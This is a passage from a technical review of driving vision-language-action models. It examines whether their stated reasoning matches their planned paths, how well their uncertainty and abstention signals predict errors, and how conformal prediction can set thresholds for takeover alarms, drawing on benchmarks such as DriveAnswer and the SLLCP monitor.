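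The written reasoning may not have caused this shift either. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* that, in OmniDrive's own design, the part that plans the path does not receive the reasoning. In such a model, counterfactual examples can change the driving only through what the model learns during training.

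### Does the criticism apply to CF-VLA?

Oh and Lee did not test CF-VLA, and they warn that their findings may not extend to specialized driving models. But CF-VLA is built on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the model in which they found the largest increase in correct Stop decisions, so CF-VLA's size is no reason to expect it to do better.

The models differ much more in their training. CF-VLA learned from far more driving data and from corrections to its own plans, while Oh and Lee fine-tuned their models on 6,661 videos. CF-VLA's corrections also go in both directions, toward speeding up as well as slowing down. In one example from the supplement to *Counterfactual VLA*, the first plan keeps a constant speed through a left turn. The reasoning cites a green light and a clear road, and the revised plan accelerates, as the human driver did. A few selected examples cannot show how often this happens, but they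 do not fit a general tendency to stop.

The labels are another reason for caution about Oh and Lee's results. A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, wrote the descriptions, the counterfactuals and the decisions treated as correct. Human reviewers judged 86 of 100 sampled videos usable and found serious errors or invented objects in the rest. On those 86, four of the five models again recognized more Stop videos with the reasoning, but InternVL2-1B recognized fewer. Judging from the percentages, only nine of the 86 appear to be labeled Stop, so one video changes a model's score on Stop videos by 11 points.

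Peng and colleagues show two cases in which CF-VLA's reasoning spoiled a reasonable plan: the unnecessary lane change on a straight road, and the car that stayed stopped because of a red light. They attribute the lane change to misread visual cues. In the red-light scene, the mistake appeared only when the model had to explain its plan. If that explanation had triggered a takeover request, the driver would have looked at the light instead of the vehicle that was the real reason to wait.

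A third case is harder to classify. Before a right-hand curve, CF-VLA generated a critique of its own plan and added a left lane change for safety. The human driver kept the lane, and CF-VLA's path stayed very close to the driver's, so it hardly showed the lane change the model had described. Peng and colleagues present this as a success. They do not report how often any of these problems occur.

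### Editing the scene, the reasoning and the instructions

Manalu and colleagues, also at KAIST, had three VLAs built for driving explain their plans, used an image editor to remove the object each explanation named, and ran the models again. The new explanations no longer mentioned the missing object. This is more encouraging than Oh and Lee's masking results, because it shows that the models did not simply repeat the same explanation. However, they removed only objects that the models had called important, so the test does not show whether removing an irrelevant object would also have changed the explanation.

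They also edited the reasoning while leaving the images unchanged, for instance by changing an explanation for moving left around a stopped truck into one for moving right. They subtracted the effect of a paraphrase to exclude changes caused by wording alone. In NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5, rewriting the decision this way shifted the planned path by an average of 0.64 metres. Blanking the cameras shifted it about five times as far, by 3.28 metres. In another model, ORION, the rewrite had no more effect than a paraphrase. In a third, AutoVLA, removing the text altogether had a larger effect than reversing the decision.

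A weak reaction can be good for safety, because a model that can see the truck should ignore a false sentence about it. But it also makes the sentence a poor explanation of the path, since the path depends little on it.

Unedited explanations can be just as unreliable. When Alpamayo-1.5's explanation gave a move to the left or right, its path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, so a driver who relied on the stated direction would anticipate the car's movement no better than by guessing. AutoVLA's path matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes on one of its two datasets. The measure may misjudge small maneuvers, because a slight move to the left on a right-hand bend can still end to the right of where the car started.

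*What Do They See?* (Panda, Maia and colleagues, 2026) measured how the path changed when a single object was removed, without considering the model's words. It used 210 street scenes and Alpamayo 1, a model from the same family. The average shifts looked sensible. Removing a traffic light shifted the path by 0.48 metres, and removing a car shifted it by 0.35 metres. The shift was larger for red lights (0.76 metres) than for green ones (0.23 metres).

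Within individual scenes, the results were much less reassuring. In some, a pedestrian who had already crossed the road influenced the path more than one who was stepping in front of the car. When the researchers repeated the test with different random seeds, only about 40% of the three most influential objects in a scene stayed among the top three. Panda and colleagues take this to mean that the model responds to the scene as a whole, but random variation between runs could also explain it. The researchers gave Alpamayo one still image from the front camera and blanked the other views it normally receives, so its behavior on the road may be steadier.

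A model can also answer questions about causes correctly and still plan badly. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested 10 driving VLAs and three general VLMs on 7,285 questions about causes in traffic scenes. Four of the 13 models scored worse than random guessing. Driving VLAs scored 2 to 34 percentage points lower than the general models that share their language component, so learning to drive apparently reduced their ability to reason about causes.

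The benchmark also includes 1,000 paths for altered scenes, so researchers can compare a model's answers with its plans. When a question changed the scene, the models either overreacted or planned almost the same path as before. Models with better answers did not reliably plan better paths. With so few models, though, only a correlation above roughly 0.6 would be statistically significant, so a moderate one could have gone undetected.

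The closed-loop evidence concerns instructions from outside the model. In *ICR-Drive*, Hamid, Cui and Liang (2026) had two language-guided driving systems repeat the same simulated routes with differently worded navigation instructions. On short routes, paraphrasing the instructions lowered the driving score of one system, LMDrive, from 70.4 to 55.5. The loss came almost entirely from unfinished routes, not from additional collisions or traffic violations. Telling LMDrive to ignore the navigation and turn the wrong way reduced the score to 36.8.

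On the full set of longer routes, LMDrive scored 35.6 with the original instructions, 40.8 with paraphrases and 45.1 with typing errors and odd capitalization. Typing errors are unlikely to improve driving, so differences of this size may be partly chance. The experiment suggests that engineers should check how sensitive a model is to wording before they let text trigger a handover, but it does not test whether a system follows its own reasoning.

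### What a stated reason can justify

These experiments tested only the steps from the camera to the model's words and plan, and none involved a driver or a takeover request. Their results best support using a stated reason to direct the driver's attention. A driver warned that someone may be behind the van knows where to look. A separate detector could confirm that the van is there, but not that someone is behind it.

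The reason is much weaker evidence that the plan is dangerous. A model that finds fault with most ordinary scenes gives the driver little information when it finds fault with this one. Training choices also affect how often a model criticizes itself. When Peng and colleagues doubled the weight of the reasoning text in training, CF-VLA reasoned in 23% of scenes instead of 15%, and its plans became slightly less accurate.

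The absence of self-criticism in a model's output is not evidence that its plan is safe. CF-VLA can skip its reasoning, and a model whose path does not depend on its stated reasoning can plan something unsafe while giving a careful-sounding explanation. At Level 3, treating the absence of criticism as approval could lead directly to a missed danger.

Engineers could test whether a warning about the van depends on the van. They would remove the van from one copy of the video, remove an irrelevant object from a second, and redraw a third without removing anything, then run the model on each copy several times. If the warning depends on the van, it should disappear only in the first copy, and the plan should change with it. Passing this test would show only that the model reacts to vans. Engineers would still need to measure how often its warnings are wrong to decide whether they justify interrupting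 a driver, because the wording of the model's reasons doesn't reveal its error rates.

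## Can a driving model tell when it lacks the evidence to decide?

A takeover alarm needs an uncertainty score that is high when the model's plan is likely to be wrong and low when the plan is sound. This score can come from the words the model generates, the variation among its plans, or its internal calculations. Its usefulness depends partly on why the model is uncertain.

### Missing knowledge and a blocked view

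Epistemic uncertainty is doubt that more data or training would reduce. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment and that training cannot eliminate it. Suppose the parked van is a mobile library with steps folded out into the road, and the model has never seen one. More examples would teach it that people climb down those steps, so its doubt is epistemic. With an ordinary delivery van, training can teach the model how often people step out from behind such vans, but not whether someone is standing behind this one.

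Training can still change how a model drives past a hidden space. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) shows a recorded run in which a pedestrian dummy emerges from a hidden position. Starting 0.3 seconds before the dummy appeared, a model with additional training planned a shorter path that ended before reaching the dummy's path, while the original model's planned path extended into it. This is only one run, and 0.3 seconds is far too short for a handover, but the result suggests that a model can learn to be cautious about what it cannot see.

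A handover could help with the mobile library, which a driver may recognize at once. Another camera or another second of driving might reveal what is behind the delivery van, but a handover would not.

### Confidence in an answer

A VLM generates text in small units called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. When it chooses between "stop" and "go", the probability of its choice can serve as a confidence score with almost no extra computation. In a test of OpenAI's GPT-4o on text questions, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that rescaled token probabilities predicted both whether an answer was correct and whether the model abstained.

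But a token probability measures how likely the model is to choose one word over another, and that likelihood need not depend on the image. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, added artificial fog to 1,000 everyday photographs and asked five small VLMs to identify an object from four options. When visibility fell to about two metres, four of the models were right about 25% of the time, as they would be by guessing. Their average token probability was still between 68% and 84%.

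Engineers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. In that fog, the same four models' average stated confidence ranged from 61% to 100%. The number is also generated text, so it has the same weakness as a stated reason.

Fauzan and Surya also measured how far confidence lagged behind accuracy as visibility fell. Accuracy fell halfway to chance at a visibility of 12 to 16 metres. In the four confident models, confidence did not fall halfway even in the thickest fog, so it would do so only at a visibility at least 6.2 times lower than accuracy did.

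The models did much better when they could choose "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide". They began to abstain at about the visibility where their accuracy fell, or slightly earlier. When the option was "I don't know", one model abstained too late. The more successful option specifies that the image is unclear, which helps in fog but might not help beside the van, where the image is clear but the van hides the relevant part of the street.

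### Doubt about a plan

Running a model several times shows how much its answers or plans disagree. *LUNA-AD* (2026), a driving system based on language models, collects several proposed decisions and has another agent rate its confidence in each. It uses these ratings to choose what to do, but a system could also abstain when the proposals disagree.

*Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (Ben-Ami, Netzer and colleagues, 2026) points out two weaknesses of measuring uncertainty by comparing several generated plans. Generating them takes extra computation, and plans can differ without any of them being unsafe. For example, a model might sometimes plan to pass the van with more room and sometimes plan to slow down behind it, although both plans may be safe. The paper's alternative needs only one plan. Many VLAs start with random numbers and turn them into a plan step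 by step, and the method calculates how sensitive those steps are to small changes. Ben-Ami and colleagues tested it on robot manipulation, so we don't yet know whether it would detect unsafe driving plans.

Agreement between samples can also be misleading, because they all come from the same model. If that model does not recognize the steps of the mobile library, it may plan to hold 50 km/h in every sample.

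Engineers would have to add a lot to a current VLA, such as NVIDIA's Alpamayo, before it could tell when it lacks the evidence to decide. Alpamayo 1 generates a single path by default, according to *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026). Alpamayo 1.5 can generate several, but *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) notes that the released model provides no confidence or other score for ranking them.

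A change in Alpamayo's explanation when its images get worse may signal that it lacks the evidence to decide. *Lost in Fog* (2026) describes a test of an earlier version, Alpamayo R1, on 1,996 driving scenarios under eight kinds of disturbance. *When and How Severely* (2026) reports that, in the same scenarios, the error in the model's planned path was 5.3 times as large when a disturbance changed its stated reasoning. However, a stronger disturbance may simply change both the reasoning and the path. A car using this signal would also have to run a 10-billion-parameter model at least twice for each decision.

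An ensemble compares several models, or several output parts of one model, trained separately on the same task. They tend to agree where they had plenty of training data, so disagreement mainly indicates epistemic uncertainty. An approximation that uses fewer computing resources runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) applied this approximation to 113,000 episodes with learned driving policies that were not VLMs. The policies failed in 15% of the most uncertain tenth of episodes and in 1% of the least uncertain tenth.

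That relationship is strong, but an alarm raised in the most uncertain tenth of episodes would still have been needless in 85% of them. Repeated runs also take time, and *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) describes them as unattractive given how quickly a car has to respond.

Another option is to train a classifier on the model's hidden state, the numbers inside the network as it processes a scene, to recognize patterns that tend to precede a failure. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) applies this approach to VLAs. The classifier runs quickly once trained, but training it requires examples of failures. *HELM* (2026) trains a related failure predictor for robot manipulation on 50,000 examples, each labeled by whether a failure followed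 within five steps. For cars, most such examples would have to come from simulation, and the classifier might miss failures that the simulator never produced.

A model's internal signals of uncertainty can also disappear just before a collision. In a test of *Hydra* (2026), a navigation model that predicts what it will see next, researchers commanded it to drive straight into an obstacle. Two internal measures of uncertainty rose as it approached. The model then generated an image of clear pavement where the obstacle had been, and both measures dropped. An alarm based only on the latest value would have switched off before the impact.

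### Calibration and telling right from wrong

A model has good calibration if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the plans to which it assigns 80% confidence, about 80% should be safe. But calibration alone does not make a score useful for an alarm. Suppose three models each produce 100 plans, of which 80 are safe:

| Model | Confidence in its plans | Calibration error | Chance of ranking a safe plan above an unsafe one |
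|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% for all 100 | 0 points | 50% |
| B | 95% for 80 plans (76 safe), 20% for the other 20 (4 safe) | 0 points | 87.5% |
| C | 99% for the same 80 plans, 60% for the other 20 | 11.2 points | 87.5% |

The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the share of safe plans, weighted by the number of plans. For model C, it is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 40 = 11.2 percentage points. The last column (AUROC) counts ties as half, so 50% is no better than guessing.

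Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help identify unsafe plans. With model B, requesting a takeover for the 20 low-confidence plans would catch 16 of the 20 unsafe plans and cause four needless requests. Model C would do equally well with a different threshold. Engineers can correct C's percentages using recorded results, but doing the same for A wouldn't make it useful. Conformal prediction can set a threshold with a statistical guarantee, but it is of little use unless the score separates safe plans from unsafe ones.

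Real driving models show the same split. Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested five VLMs. On questions from French driving theory tests, DriveFusionQA had the lowest calibration error, at 13.5 points, but an AUROC of only 49%, so it resembles model A. On questions about street scenes from nuScenes, Qwen3.5-9B had the highest AUROC of the five, at 67%, but a calibration error of 49.5 points. Alpamayo 1.5 had an AUROC of 57% on the theory questions and 52% on the street scenes. The AUROC figures use a separate uncertainty score that considers how much the image contributed to the answer, so another score might do better.

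Bad images make the problem worse. When Mammen and colleagues added glare to the nuScenes images, Qwen's accuracy fell from 42.1% to 29.5%, and its calibration error rose to 63.4 points. A confidence threshold chosen using images without glare could therefore fail when the sun is low.

Overconfidence can also look like efficient driving. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2026) compared motion-prediction systems and found that a planner with poorly calibrated predictions made more progress on short routes because its predictions missed some of the risks.

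### Answers without a picture

*AutoTrust* (Hua, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compared four driving VLMs with two general ones, including on how they handle missing information. The driving models made more factual errors but handled uncertainty better, so Hua and colleagues judged the two groups about equally trustworthy on facts overall.

The next year, *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, by Xie, Kong and colleagues, reported less favorable results from a benchmark called DriveBench. It tested 12 VLMs on driving questions with clean images, 15 kinds of degraded images, or no images. GPT-4o scored 75.8 on planning questions with clean images and 73.2 without any. Some other models did much worse without images, but many still produced plausible answers. The models could recognize degraded images but acknowledged the degradation only when asked directly.

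Xie and colleagues attribute much of this apparent robustness to guessable questions and lenient scoring. In the dataset they started from, "going ahead" was the correct answer to 78.6% of the multiple-choice questions about the car's movement, though they rebalanced the answers for DriveBench. Degrading a whole image also does not establish whether a particular question can still be answered. A red light may still be recognizable through rain, and even a sharp image is not enough to judge a pedestrian's speed if it is the only one available.

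### Matched questions with and without enough evidence

*Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) introduces DriveAnswer, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell when it has enough visual evidence to answer. It contains 20,151 questions about 802 nuScenes scenes. The model gets each question once with sufficient visual evidence and once without a necessary part of it. The fact in question stays the same, but the model should abstain in the second case.

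DriveAnswer first provides images from several moments and then only one for a question such as whether a pedestrian is moving. Other questions are about where objects are, how their positions change, or whether another camera shows something missing from the first view. In about 60% of the versions with insufficient evidence, every object in the question is still visible, so a model cannot succeed just by checking whether the objects are there. A human reviewer checked 120 questions and agreed that the evidence was sufficient in 117 of the full versions and insufficient in 117 of the reduced ones.

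The main test has 2,830 pairs from 38 scenes that do not appear in the training data. A model succeeds on a pair only if it answers correctly when the evidence is sufficient and abstains when it is not. The table shows the results before any training on DriveAnswer.

| Model | Correct with sufficient evidence | Both versions right | Answers despite insufficient evidence | Abstains despite sufficient evidence |
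|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 67.31% | 44.35% | 30.42% | 6.54% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.81% | 17.42% | 50.74% | 11.77% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 55.44% | 13.71% | 55.94% | 13.18% |
| Molmo2-ER | 53.64% | 14.13% | 58.98% | 17.39% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 39.47% | 8.62% | 70.64% | 6.64% |

All five models answered without sufficient evidence far more often than they abstained needlessly. For a takeover alarm, that would mean more missed dangers than needless requests, although an unsupported answer is not always wrong or dangerous. Questions about motion were especially difficult. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 83% of them correctly when it had several images, but when it had only one, it still answered 98% of them instead of abstaining.

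Gemma did much better at detecting that it had no images at all. In a control test without images, it abstained on 96% of the questions it should have been able to answer with them. It is harder to detect that one necessary piece of evidence is missing from an otherwise normal view, as with the parked van.

### Teaching a model to abstain

Nguyen and colleagues then trained Gemma to give the correct answer when the evidence was sufficient and to abstain when it was not. The share of pairs it got right rose from 44.35% to 81.20%, and unsupported answers fell from 30.42% to 0.42%. Needless abstentions also fell, from 6.54% to 2.76%, so the training did not simply make it more reluctant to answer. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the share of pairs answered correctly rose from 17.42% to 82.86%.

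Models that abstained at the right time could not always point to the evidence. After this training, Gemma correctly marked all the relevant objects for only 49.58% of the questions. Adding training on where to look raised that share to 73.00% but barely changed how many pairs Gemma got right.

*HumblePRM* (2026), a training method for general VLMs, also separates describing an image from judging whether the description justifies a conclusion. In one of its examples, a model correctly describes unlabeled capsules but still treats them as safe. A driving model could describe the van correctly without recognizing that the space behind it matters.

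The gains on DriveAnswer may not carry over to the road. On questions about whether another camera provides the missing information, the trained Qwen model got every pair right but marked all the relevant objects in only 1% of cases. The version with insufficient evidence leaves out the other camera's image, and each image the model receives is labelled with its camera and time. The model could therefore have learned to abstain whenever an image is missing, without considering what the images show. The control test without images does not rule this out, because Nguyen and colleagues ran it only on the untrained Gemma model.

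Such a shortcut would fail beside the parked van, where every camera works and every image arrives on time. Researchers could test for it by removing an irrelevant image, after which the model should still answer. They could also keep all the images but choose scenes where a vehicle hides an object needed for the decision.

DriveAnswer also uses only nuScenes, and its training and test questions are of the same types. Other roads may require different evidence. *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?* (Wang and Nalisnick, 2026) found that simply prompting VLMs to abstain when uncertain made them nearly perfectly reliable in several tests with everyday images. The same approach failed when the models had to classify galaxies, because they lacked the specialist knowledge to judge their uncertainty. A driving model that can't identify what a mobile library's steps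 are for may also fail to recognise that it should check them for people.

### How close does this come to a takeover decision?

DriveAnswer includes 1,132 questions in which the model must choose "proceed", "slow" or "stop", or abstain. When the evidence was insufficient, four of the five untrained models always chose an action, and the fifth did so in 97.5% of cases. Gemma, which often abstained on other questions, never did so here.

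When Nguyen and colleagues included these questions in the training, Gemma and Qwen abstained in 98% to 100% of the cases with insufficient evidence. With sufficient evidence, they chose the right action in only 63% to 76% of cases, depending on the model and training method. Always choosing "slow" would have been right in 77% of them (124 of 161). That strategy would miss all 27 cases that required stopping, so its higher accuracy does not mean it would drive better. Still, the results give little reason to trust the trained models' choice of action.

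The correct actions also come from fixed rules about the distance and movement of other road users, including a 20-metre threshold for slowing down. At 50 km/h, a car covers 20 metres in 1.4 seconds, far less than a ten-second time budget. Since the rules use the recorded paths of known road users, a pedestrian who stayed hidden behind the van throughout the recording would probably not affect the correct action.

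The images also differ from those available in a moving car. DriveAnswer gives the model images from before and after the moment of the decision for questions with sufficient evidence, but only images from that moment for questions with insufficient evidence. A real car has the earlier images but never the later ones, and DriveAnswer does not test that combination. Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating these questions as a test of driving in real time.

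Even with realistic images, a model's abstention would not always justify asking the driver to take over, because the model may still have enough evidence to slow down. A closer test of the takeover decision would use only past images and count a takeover request as correct only when the model lacks enough evidence for any action the car could take.

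## What can a statistical guarantee promise about missed dangers?

Turning an uncertainty score into an alarm requires choosing a threshold that triggers it. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past cases to choose this threshold so that the error rate stays within a limit set in advance. For a takeover alarm, the limit might be missing at most 10% of unsafe plans. The guarantee holds even if the driving model is inaccurate or overconfident, but only if new cases resemble the past ones in a precise sense.

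### From calibration examples to a threshold

The method starts with a trained model and a set of calibration examples, which are cases with known outcomes that the model did not see in training. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the procedure. Applied to a model that estimates whether a plan is safe or unsafe, it works as follows:

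1. Engineers calculate a nonconformity score for each calibration example, which is high when the model's output fits the true outcome badly. A common choice is one minus the probability that the model gave to the true label. If a plan led to a collision and the model had put the risk at 30%, the score is 0.7.
2. They choose a threshold that is at least as high as the desired share of these scores, such as 90%.
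3. For a new plan, they calculate the score that each label would have if it were the true one. Every label with a score at or below the threshold goes into the prediction set.

Coverage is the probability that this set contains the true label. To guarantee coverage of at least 1 − α with n calibration examples, the threshold has to be the k-th smallest score, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

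Suppose engineers have 856 unsafe calibration frames (single camera images) and tolerate a miss rate of 10%. Then k is (856 + 1) × 0.9 = 771.3, rounded up to 772, where the added 1 accounts for the new frame. The threshold is the 772nd smallest calibration score. If the new frame is also unsafe and resembles the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 857 places in the combined ranking. The alarm misses the frame if its score lands in the top 85 places, which has a probability of 85/857, or 9.9%.

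The guarantee limits missed dangers even if the score is poor. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* with an alarm for a robot that might fail to grasp an object. When they replaced the score with random numbers, the alarm still missed no more failures than they had allowed, but it also sounded in 90 to 95% of the cases in which the grasp would have succeeded. The number of needless alarms depends on how well the score separates safe cases from unsafe ones.

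Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 10% requires at least nine unsafe examples, 1% requires 99, and 0.1% requires 999. With fewer, the threshold falls beyond the end of the list of scores, and the guarantee holds only if the alarm sounds every time. The guaranteed rate is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that with 1,000 examples and a 90% target, actual coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%, so an alarm with a 10% limit could miss 12% of dangers.

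### Why rare dangers need their own threshold

Suppose 50 of 1,000 plans are unsafe and a monitor labels every plan safe. Its prediction set contains the true label for 95% of plans, which satisfies a 90% guarantee, yet it misses all 50 unsafe plans. An average guarantee allows this because it limits the error rate over all plans, and most of them are safe.

The remedy is to calibrate each label separately, so that the threshold for "safe" or "unsafe" comes only from plans that turned out to have that label. The system does not need the true label of a new plan, since it compares the score for each possible label with that label's threshold. The resulting set can contain "safe", "unsafe", both labels or neither. If the alarm sounds whenever the set contains "unsafe", the 10% limit applies to the share of unsafe plans that are missed.

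Separate thresholds also help when dangers are rarer on the road than in the calibration data. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* describes how a single threshold for all classes no longer gave the promised coverage when the researchers changed how common each class was. The unsafe threshold avoids this problem because adding or removing safe examples doesn't change it.

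Luo and colleagues used this approach for a driver-warning system tested on recorded drives. The system predicted how other road users would move and warned if one was likely to come too close. With 50 to 70 unsafe examples from nuScenes, the share of missed dangers stayed within the calculated limit, and the system gave needless warnings in fewer than 1% of safe cases. When the score is good, a guarantee on missed dangers can therefore come with few needless warnings. Because the drives were recorded, no driver received or responded to the warnings.

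### SLLCP: a guarantee on top of a VLM

Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, built a monitor that checks a planned path before the car follows it. The researchers, at the University of Michigan, call their method Split Label-Localized Conformal Prediction (SLLCP). It can check paths from any planner:

1. Software draws the planned path on the image from the front camera, with a mark for every half second of driving, and adds a fixed prompt about whether the path is safe.
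2. A frozen VLM, meaning one whose parameters do not change, processes the image and the prompt. The monitor ignores its answer and reads its hidden state just before it would generate "safe" or "unsafe".
3. A linear classifier turns the hidden state into a probability that the path is unsafe. Marques and colleagues trained it on 19,528 frames with known outcomes.
4. The monitor places the new frame on a two-dimensional map of hidden states, on which frames that the VLM represents similarly tend to lie close together. It then sets a local threshold for each label from the scores of the same 19,528 frames, giving more weight to nearby ones.
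5. It adds a correction to each local threshold, because the local thresholds alone carry no guarantee. The corrections come from a separate set of 5,606 frames.
6. It includes each label with a score at or below its corrected threshold, and sounds the alarm if the set contains "unsafe".

The separate set contains the 856 unsafe frames from the worked example. For each frame, the researchers subtracted the local threshold from the score. The 772nd smallest difference is the correction for the "unsafe" label. If the local threshold near a parked van is 0.60 and the correction is 0.05, the monitor sounds the alarm when the score for "unsafe" is 0.65 or less, that is, when the classifier estimates the risk at 35% or more.

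Local weighting adapts the threshold to the scene, but the guarantee still averages over all unsafe frames. SLLCP could miss most dangers beside parked vans and still meet its limit on missed dangers by catching nearly all the others. Marques and colleagues note that coverage cannot be guaranteed for every possible input with finite data unless further assumptions are made.

### What the monitor caught in simulation

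The researchers tested SLLCP in CARLA, on paths planned by SimLingo. The scenarios came from the benchmark in *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), which was designed to expose planners' weaknesses. In some scenarios, pedestrians walk on the road. In others, a wall blocks the road, usually printed with a life-size picture of a road. Across the whole benchmark, SimLingo's success rate was 79.3% on routes with familiar situations and 55.0% on matching routes with unfamiliar ones.

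A frame counted as unsafe if following the planned path for 2.5 seconds led to a collision. The test used 15,321 frames, 2,489 of them unsafe, from scenarios not used for calibration. It covered two VLMs, Qwen3-VL-8B and NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason2-8B. The table also includes versions of SLLCP with one part removed.

| Monitor | Qwen: unsafe frames flagged | Qwen: safe frames flagged | Cosmos: unsafe frames flagged | Cosmos: safe frames flagged |
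|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM's own answer | 4.6% | 0.3% | 39.1% | 1.9% |
| VLM's own score, more cautious rule | 20.1% | 2.1% | 78.1% | 37.3% |
| SLLCP with one correction for both labels | 70.9% | 15.4% | 66.7% | 11.9% |
| SLLCP without local weighting | 77.5% | 27.7% | 80.5% | 30.4% |
| SLLCP without the two-dimensional map | 84.3% | 41.6% | 82.4% | 37.9% |
| SLLCP without the linear classifier | 99.2% | 95.6% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
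| Full SLLCP | 89.6% | 51.8% | 88.4% | 44.5% |

With Qwen, full SLLCP flagged about 2,230 of the 2,489 unsafe frames, compared with about 115 for the VLM's own answer. It also flagged about 6,650 of the 12,832 safe frames. Three out of four alarms were therefore false, even though 16% of the test frames were unsafe, a much larger share than in ordinary driving.

Without the linear classifier, the monitor flagged almost everything, so the VLM's hidden state must contain information about danger that its stated answer does not reflect well.

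The case for local weighting is weaker. Adding it to the Qwen version raised the share of unsafe frames flagged by 12 percentage points and the share of safe frames flagged by 24. The other partial versions that kept the classifier show a similar ratio, with about two more points of safe frames flagged for each extra point of unsafe frames. Lowering a threshold could produce the same pattern, so local weighting may have made the monitor more cautious without making it better at telling safe paths from unsafe ones. Testing this would require lowering the threshold of the version without local weighting until it also flagged 89.6% of unsafe frames, then comparing the false alarms.

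That version also shows what happens when the conditions for the guarantee do not hold. Despite its separate thresholds and 10% limit, it missed 22.5% of the unsafe frames with Qwen. Full SLLCP missed 10.4% with Qwen and 11.6% with Cosmos. Chance could explain these small excesses over 10% if the guarantee applied, but Marques and colleagues acknowledge that their data violate its assumptions. The detection rate of nearly 90% is therefore an experimental finding about these scenarios, and the mathematics does not guarantee it elsewhere.

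### When the set contains both labels

Both "safe" and "unsafe" appeared in 37.6% of all prediction sets with Qwen and 33.6% with Cosmos. These ambiguous sets count as alarms because they contain "unsafe". They make up about 65% of the alarms with either VLM.

Marques and colleagues suggest that an ambiguous set, which contains both labels, could trigger a different response from a set that contains only "unsafe". A car might slow down in the first case and ask the driver to take over in the second.

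This division could considerably reduce needless requests. The "safe" label has its own 10% limit, so if the guarantee holds, no more than about 10% of safe frames should produce a set that omits "safe". But Marques and colleagues report coverage only for the "unsafe" label, so it is unclear whether the "safe" limit held in their test.

With alarms divided this way, the 10% limit on missed dangers applies only to the two kinds together. If the monitor requested a takeover only when the set contained "unsafe" alone, its requests would miss more than 10% of the dangers, and the car would have to handle those by slowing down. An ambiguous set, like a single confidence score, also does not show why the monitor is uncertain.

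### Using the planner's doubt

SLLCP uses the VLM's hidden state to find similar calibration examples. *Context-Aware Conformal Prediction for VLM-Based Driving Scene QA*, on the site of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, adds the driving planner's uncertainty and the stability of its planned paths from one moment to the next. If the planner keeps switching between passing a van and waiting behind it, the scene is probably hard, even if the VLM gives a confident answer.

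The method produces sets of possible answers to questions about driving scenes. The researchers tested it with six VLMs on 16,655 question-answer pairs from *WaymoQA* (2025), a dataset about safety-critical situations. They ordered the cases by the VLM's uncertainty and looked for the range with the lowest coverage. Using the planner's signals improved coverage in that range for all six VLMs. It also raised average coverage in the worst-served groups, which matters because ordinary conformal prediction can perform badly on rare question types and high-risk scenes. Giving more weight to similar calibration examples produced the best results, but made the answer sets slightly larger.

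These results show that a planner can provide information about difficulty that the VLM's own signals lack. However, the results are about answers to questions, not the safety of a planned path.

### Consecutive frames and unfamiliar conditions

The guarantee depends on the new case and the calibration examples being exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. The new case is then statistically no different from the calibration examples. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) explain in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* that gradual changes in the data or correlations over time or space can break this condition.

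Consecutive video frames are strongly correlated. If a monitor misjudges one frame of the approach to a van, it will probably misjudge the next as well. SLLCP's 40,455 frames came from only 90 simulated drives in 30 scenarios, so its 856 unsafe calibration frames contain much less information than 856 separate dangers would.

A miss rate counted in frames also doesn't show how often a driver would get no warning at all. A 10% miss rate could mean that the alarm stays silent throughout one dangerous approach in ten, or that it sounds in every dangerous approach but drops out for a tenth of the frames. The SLLCP results don't distinguish between these cases.

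Luo and colleagues dealt with correlation by drawing only one trajectory at random from each recorded scene. Any single new moment can then be exchangeable with the calibration examples, although it still resembles the moment before it. They acknowledge that misses may still cluster, which would matter less to one driver, who rarely meets several dangers, than to a company with a large fleet. They found little sign of clustering in their driving data, but the test data also contained only one trajectory per scene, so this check could not detect repeated misses within a single approach.

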